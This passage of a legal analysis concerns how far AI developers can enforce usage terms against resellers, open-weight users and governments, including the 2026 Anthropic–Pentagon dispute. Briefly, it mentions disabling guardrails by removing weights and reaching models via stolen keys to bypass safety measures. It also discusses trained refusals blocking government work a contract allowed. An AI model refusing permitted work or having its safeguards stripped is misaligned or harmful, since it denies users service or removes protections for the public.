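A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in 2024. X, the social network, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup ruled that X's claims would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. X had only a nonexclusive license to its users' posts but wanted to exclude others from using them. Enforcing its terms would also override fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and restrict access to material that Congress had left open to all.

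These cases most threaten clause 5, the no-competing-use term. A company that trains a model on Tarnwick's outputs is copying text that Tarnwick probably doesn't own, much as Google copied lyrics that Genius didn't own. Even if Tarnwick claimed a copyright, it might not be able to enforce the clause. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner's license had barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years.

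Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms like clause 2 to do better. They imagine a group that breaks OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT to write replies for a disinformation campaign. The group copies text, but OpenAI objects to the deception, which could be the extra element a court requires. Alsup also wrote that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, and a ban on malware similarly serves a public purpose. Henderson and Lemley think very specific terms with little connection to copying have the best chance. That favors Schedule B's short list over a general duty to use the model responsibly.

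### Has any developer sued?

When they wrote, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its use terms. Developers had suspended accounts and sometimes threatened to sue.

One lawsuit comes close to an exception, but a cloud distributor brought it. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on December 19, 2024, for allegedly using stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud and produce harmful images. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the group built the tools, others sold them in different tiers of service, and customers made the images, so the group worked much like an illegal chain of resellers. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers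 Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order.

Microsoft said that the group had broken its acceptable use policy and code of conduct, but its amended complaint lists no claim for breach of contract. It relies on laws against computer misuse, racketeering and other wrongs, including interference with contracts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer system do not commit the federal offense of exceeding authorized access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who uses a stolen key, unlike a paying customer, has no permission at all, so Microsoft's lawsuit does little to show that a developer can enforce its terms against a paying customer.

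As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued a customer for damages or an injunction over a breach of its use terms. Anthropic has had the most obvious reasons to sue, given the copying it alleged in February 2026. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in June the company also accused Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges, but in a letter to US lawmakers, not in a lawsuit. *License to Distill*, an undated analysis by the investment firm Variant, discusses an Anthropic lawsuit over distillation only as a hypothetical.

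Henderson and Lemley suggest that one reason for this restraint is that a developer that won a case about its own terms would help other companies sue it. Developers train their models on material from those companies' websites, often despite terms that forbid it. Reddit has already sued Anthropic for taking users' posts, and Anthropic had the case moved to federal court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* reports that the judge sent it back to state court after rejecting Anthropic's argument that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims, including the one for breach of contract. That ruling would also help Anthropic enforce its own terms.

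The ruling is also part of the best reply to Henderson and Lemley. Reddit's claims resembled X's, and a judge in the same federal district as Alsup reached the opposite result, so preemption is less of a threat than Alsup's opinion alone suggests. But the ruling only settled which court would hear the case, and it does not bind other judges. Claims that don't depend on a promise could still be preempted. In December 2025 a court held that copyright law preempted a publisher's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

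More importantly, a reseller contract differs from the terms of a public website. Alsup stressed that he was not dealing with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", a phrase that fits Tarnwick's deal with a cloud distributor well. Resellers also promise to pay, and courts are less likely to hold a contract preempted when it includes such a promise. Clause 2 mostly limits what customers ask a service to do, so Tarnwick can prove a breach without claiming any right over the text the service produces. I think an American court would probably enforce the clause against a reseller that signed it.

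The lack of lawsuits also does not prove that the terms are weak, because a developer that can close an account the same day has little reason to spend years in court. Companies that cannot take back what they have supplied do sue. In November 2025 Fastcase, a supplier of legal data, sued the AI company Alexi over the limits on use in their license. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) treats the case as a warning against vague terms. Tarnwick should therefore define its banned uses precisely.

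### Why control ends after a sale

Before AI, suppliers often used patents or copyrights instead of contracts to try to control people they had never dealt with. Courts limited this through the doctrine of exhaustion, which ends the owner's right to control a particular copy or article once the owner has sold it.

In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel, *The Castaway*, setting a retail price of one dollar and warning that selling for less would infringe the copyright. The department store Macy's, which had bought most of its copies from wholesalers and had not promised the publisher anything, sold the book for 89 cents. The Supreme Court ruled for Macy's because the right to sell copies did not include a right to control later sales by printing a notice in them.

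The Court applied the same idea to patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought empties from those customers, refilled them and sold them. Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for infringing its patents. The Court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in the cartridges by selling them, however clear its restrictions were. Lexmark might still sue the customers for breaking their agreements, but Impression Products had no such agreement with Lexmark.

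If Tarnwick sold copies of its model, an unwelcome buyer could get one from a secondhand dealer and ignore Schedule B. Selling access avoids this problem because customers get no copy to resell, and Tarnwick or its distributor can refuse their next request. Tarnwick needs no patent, copyright or court order to do that. Even if a judge refused to enforce clause 2, Tarnwick could normally still close the account, unless it had promised continued service or the competition rules on refusing to sell prevented it.

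### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop people from using the model by closing their accounts, because they can run such an open-weight model on their own machines. Meta asks people who download its Llama models from the official source to click to accept a license first. But others often re-upload models elsewhere with the license altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never see the original terms.

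Developers of ordinary open-source software can enforce license conditions against strangers because the code is usually protected by copyright. Anyone who copies the code then needs permission, which the license gives only on certain conditions. Someone who breaks those conditions can be liable for infringement even if they never agreed to the license. If model weights aren't protected by copyright, people who obtain a copy need no permission, and the conditions bind only those who agreed to them.

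If courts recognize copyright in weights, they would also have to decide whether a download counts as a sale. The Ninth Circuit held in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) that a software company could avoid exhaustion by licensing its copies under significant restrictions instead of selling them. The EU's highest court, however, treated a download as a sale in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012) because the customer had paid for the right to use the program indefinitely. Most open-weight models are free to download, so that decision may not apply to them.

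Technical safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse by customers whom the terms do not bind. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing about 3 percent of a model's weights disabled its safety guardrails. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid removing safety measures, with no exception for honest research. That rule may deter careful researchers from testing the model, and it does not stop criminals.

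The terms still have some value because a large company may follow them to avoid a dispute, even one it would probably win. But a developer that considers a use too dangerous to permit should not publish the weights and rely on a license to prevent it.

### When the law orders a developer to bind its licensees

California now requires some developers to include a particular safety term in their licenses. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. These companies must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems create, so that people can later identify the material as AI-generated. They must also offer a free tool for detecting it. The Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but lawmakers delayed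 it to match the EU's timetable. The first duties, including the one on licenses, began on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) and the National Law Review.

A company that licenses its system must require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the marker. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can't, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. If Tarnwick were large enough and licensed an image generator to Birch, and Birch removed the marker to please its customers, Tarnwick would have four days after finding out to end the license.

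Once Tarnwick revokes the license, the Act itself requires Birch to stop, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the contract. The attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney can seek an injunction against Birch. Tarnwick faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day is a separate violation, so a ten-day delay could cost it $50,000 for one license. Henderson and Lemley, writing before the Act took effect, expected licensees to have little incentive to comply. The power to seek an injunction partly answers that concern, at least for licensees the state can identify.

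The duty to revoke applies only if the developer knows about the change, so a developer that never checks may never have to act, and the $5,000 penalty gives it little reason to check. With an open-weight model, the people hardest to reach are those who downloaded a copy from someone else and never had a license that the developer could revoke. A further rule partly addresses this by barring websites that offer models for download, from January 2027, from knowingly providing ones that fail to add the required markers.

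California's rule is about labeling, so it does not make clause 2 compulsory, and it does not cover the text that the claims program produces. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly instead of asking developers to do it by contract. Legislatures have already banned much of what Schedule B lists. For example, breaking into computers and making sexual material about children are crimes whether or not anyone has accepted a license. Clause 2 matters most because it lets a developer or reseller cut off a customer long before a prosecutor could bring a case.

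## Can a developer hold a government customer to its use terms?

A government is harder to hold to a use term than an insurer. It can insist on its own contract language, it often buys through contractors that depend on its business, and it is difficult to sue. Drug makers faced these problems before AI developers, when prisons wanted their drugs for executions.

### Drugs for executions

American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection use drugs that hospitals also give to patients. Manufacturers that objected to this use began to restrict distribution. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck began screening orders for its sedative pentobarbital and refusing those from prisons in states that carried out executions. In May 2016 Pfizer limited seven drugs to selected wholesalers and distributors, which had to promise not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers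 had to certify that they wanted the drugs for patient care. Like Tarnwick's clause 2, Pfizer's system banned a use and made distributors help enforce the ban.

Arkansas still obtained a Pfizer drug, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. The distributor McKesson sold it to the state's prison department in July 2016. McKesson said the department had ordered it under a doctor's medical license without disclosing that it was for executions. McKesson refunded the price and asked for the drug back, but the department kept it. In April 2017, as Arkansas prepared to execute eight men in eleven days, McKesson sued, arguing that the state had misled the company and had no right to keep the drug.

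A judge blocked the use of the drug, then joined a demonstration against the death penalty the same day. The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the order and took the judge off death penalty cases. McKesson sued again, and on April 19 a second judge, Alice Gray, also ordered the state not to use the drug. The state supreme court suspended that order the next day, and Arkansas executed four of the eight men by the end of the month.

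Alvogen did better in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier on July 11, 2018, using Alvogen's sedative midazolam, which it had bought through the distributor Cardinal Health. Alvogen sued the day before, arguing that Nevada knew the company opposed this use and had obtained the drug by implying that it was for patients. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez blocked the use of the drug hours before the scheduled execution and extended the ban in September. She thought Alvogen would probably win because a buyer that knew of the company's controls could not claim to have bought in good faith. Dozier died by suicide in January 2019.

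These were emergency rulings, so they settle little about the law. But they suggest that a manufacturer can have a claim against a state it has no contract with if the state obtained the product by deception, and that a clear warning before the sale strengthens that claim. Such a claim does not help against a government that openly rejects the restriction before it buys, as the US Department of Defense did with Anthropic's terms in 2026.

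### The Pentagon's demand

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of that dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through contractors. Palantir, which makes data analysis software for governments, announced that year that it would offer them Claude on AWS's cloud. Other contractors built Claude into their own products. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, also made a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

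The contractors that supplied Claude to the department had to accept a special version of Anthropic's usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Tarnwick's Schedule B is stricter, because its ban on hacking covers attacks that armed forces can sometimes carry out lawfully.

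Anthropic could not enforce the two bans by technical means. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model, shut it down or take it back. It therefore had only a contractual promise to rely on, though it could refuse to supply the next model.

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that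 existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not prevent the misuse that worried the company.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

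The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

A conversation between Anthropic and a contractor became part of the department's case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation even though its terms with the main contractor clearly allowed that use. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor supporting the operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object, and Michael identified nothing the company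 did to stop the use. A developer that suspects a breach would normally start by asking its reseller, but even that question can look like interference when the final customer is an army in the middle of an operation.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges to one of the designations can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the other designation and the two public orders. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Defense contractors then could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. The department reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

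Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The designation before her rested on a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this law covers secret acts, such as planting malicious code, and not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department had not seriously considered milder measures, such as buying from someone else. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead.

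She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and according to the memorandum, the company's risk level had risen partly because of its conduct in the press. The department's fear of sabotage was hard to believe because it had just threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation Michael emailed that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also given Anthropic no proper chance to respond before it acted. But Lin did not order the department to accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier.

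In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. The majority also found that the department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

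| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do to the system | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate, because it came after the decision | Fair |
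| Result | Designation and both public orders unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. "Any person" can include a friendly American company, and "manipulate" sounds less hostile than "subvert". But the 2018 definition begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress had similar dangers in mind. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

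The judges also understood the facts differently. Lin discussed one case in which Claude had refused requests from a government agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with its partners to fix the problem. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. If opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the department could exclude any AI developer.

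Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Her objection is persuasive for the two contractual bans, because a contract term cannot make software fail during a battle and Anthropic had announced its terms openly. It is weaker for refusals that Anthropic trains into the model, because those can stop a task even when the contract allows it.

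The government's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, comes from Thayer (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, but it does not explain why Hegseth also needed to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

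On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December the court appears not to have decided whether to rehear the case.

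### Why this was not a competition case

Neither court considered whether Anthropic's terms restricted competition. The D.C. Circuit decided that the department could exclude a supplier that refused the department's terms. It did not decide that the supplier had been wrong to offer different ones. Similarly, an insurance company's refusal to sign clause 3 because it dislikes monitoring would not make the clause unlawful. Lin's ruling does not help a developer defend its terms under competition law, because she held only that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully.

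Some of the evidence would still matter in a competition case. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. That statement would count against a plaintiff's claim that Anthropic had the market power to impose its terms, because it suggests that a buyer who wanted a model without the two bans could get one, although it doesn't show that the other models were equally good.

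Competition law also does little to protect developers from federal government pressure. Hegseth's order to contractors resembled the Toys "R" Us campaign against the warehouse clubs, and Lin called the order a "secondary boycott". But in a 2004 case about the Postal Service, the Supreme Court held that the federal government is not liable under the antitrust laws. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the Constitution and the statutes that govern federal agencies.

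### How a buyer can undo a flow-down clause

Under Hegseth's January order, the department's AI contracts must allow any lawful use. A reseller that signs such a contract cannot also honor clause 2 if Schedule B forbids something the department may lawfully do.

Suppose Alder sells a defense agency $20 million of software a year, and $2 million of it runs on Tarnwick's model. The agency insists on terms that allow "any lawful use". If Alder accepts without telling Tarnwick, it breaks clause 2, and Tarnwick can sue Alder or stop supplying it. If Alder refuses, it may lose the $20 million. If switching to a competitor's model costs $500,000, Alder will probably switch. Tarnwick's clause is valid in each case, but it doesn't bind the agency, which has promised Tarnwick nothing.

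Anthropic similarly lost business, even outside the defense sector. One partner that was paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. The company estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the department. It expected the total loss in 2026 to reach several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these estimates.

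The department uses flow-down clauses too. On March 5 its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. He extended the ban to all contracts with defense companies and told officials to write it into current and future ones. The 2018 law also lets an agency bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier for the agency's work. A contractor might therefore have to check its own suppliers for Claude, much as Tarnwick wants resellers to check their customers for malware. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

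Selling directly would give Tarnwick a contract with the agency, but the "any lawful use" requirement covers direct sales too. Even if an official agreed to an exception, a company that sues the federal government for breach of contract can usually win only money, not a court order to stop the forbidden use. A subcontractor generally cannot sue the government, because its contract is with the main contractor. If the model ran on a classified network, Tarnwick might never learn of a breach.

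Tarnwick could instead train the model to refuse the uses it considers most dangerous. These refusals would work without anyone's promise, no matter how many resellers the model passed through before reaching the agency. But the D.C. Circuit counted trained refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk, so Tarnwick should at least disclose them and let the agency test the model before buying it.

Tarnwick's remaining option is not to supply the agency. It can decide this alone for its direct sales, but to stop its resellers from supplying the agency, it needs a customer restriction such as clause 4. Such a restriction is riskier in the EU, where a supplier generally may not keep its resellers from bidding for public contracts.
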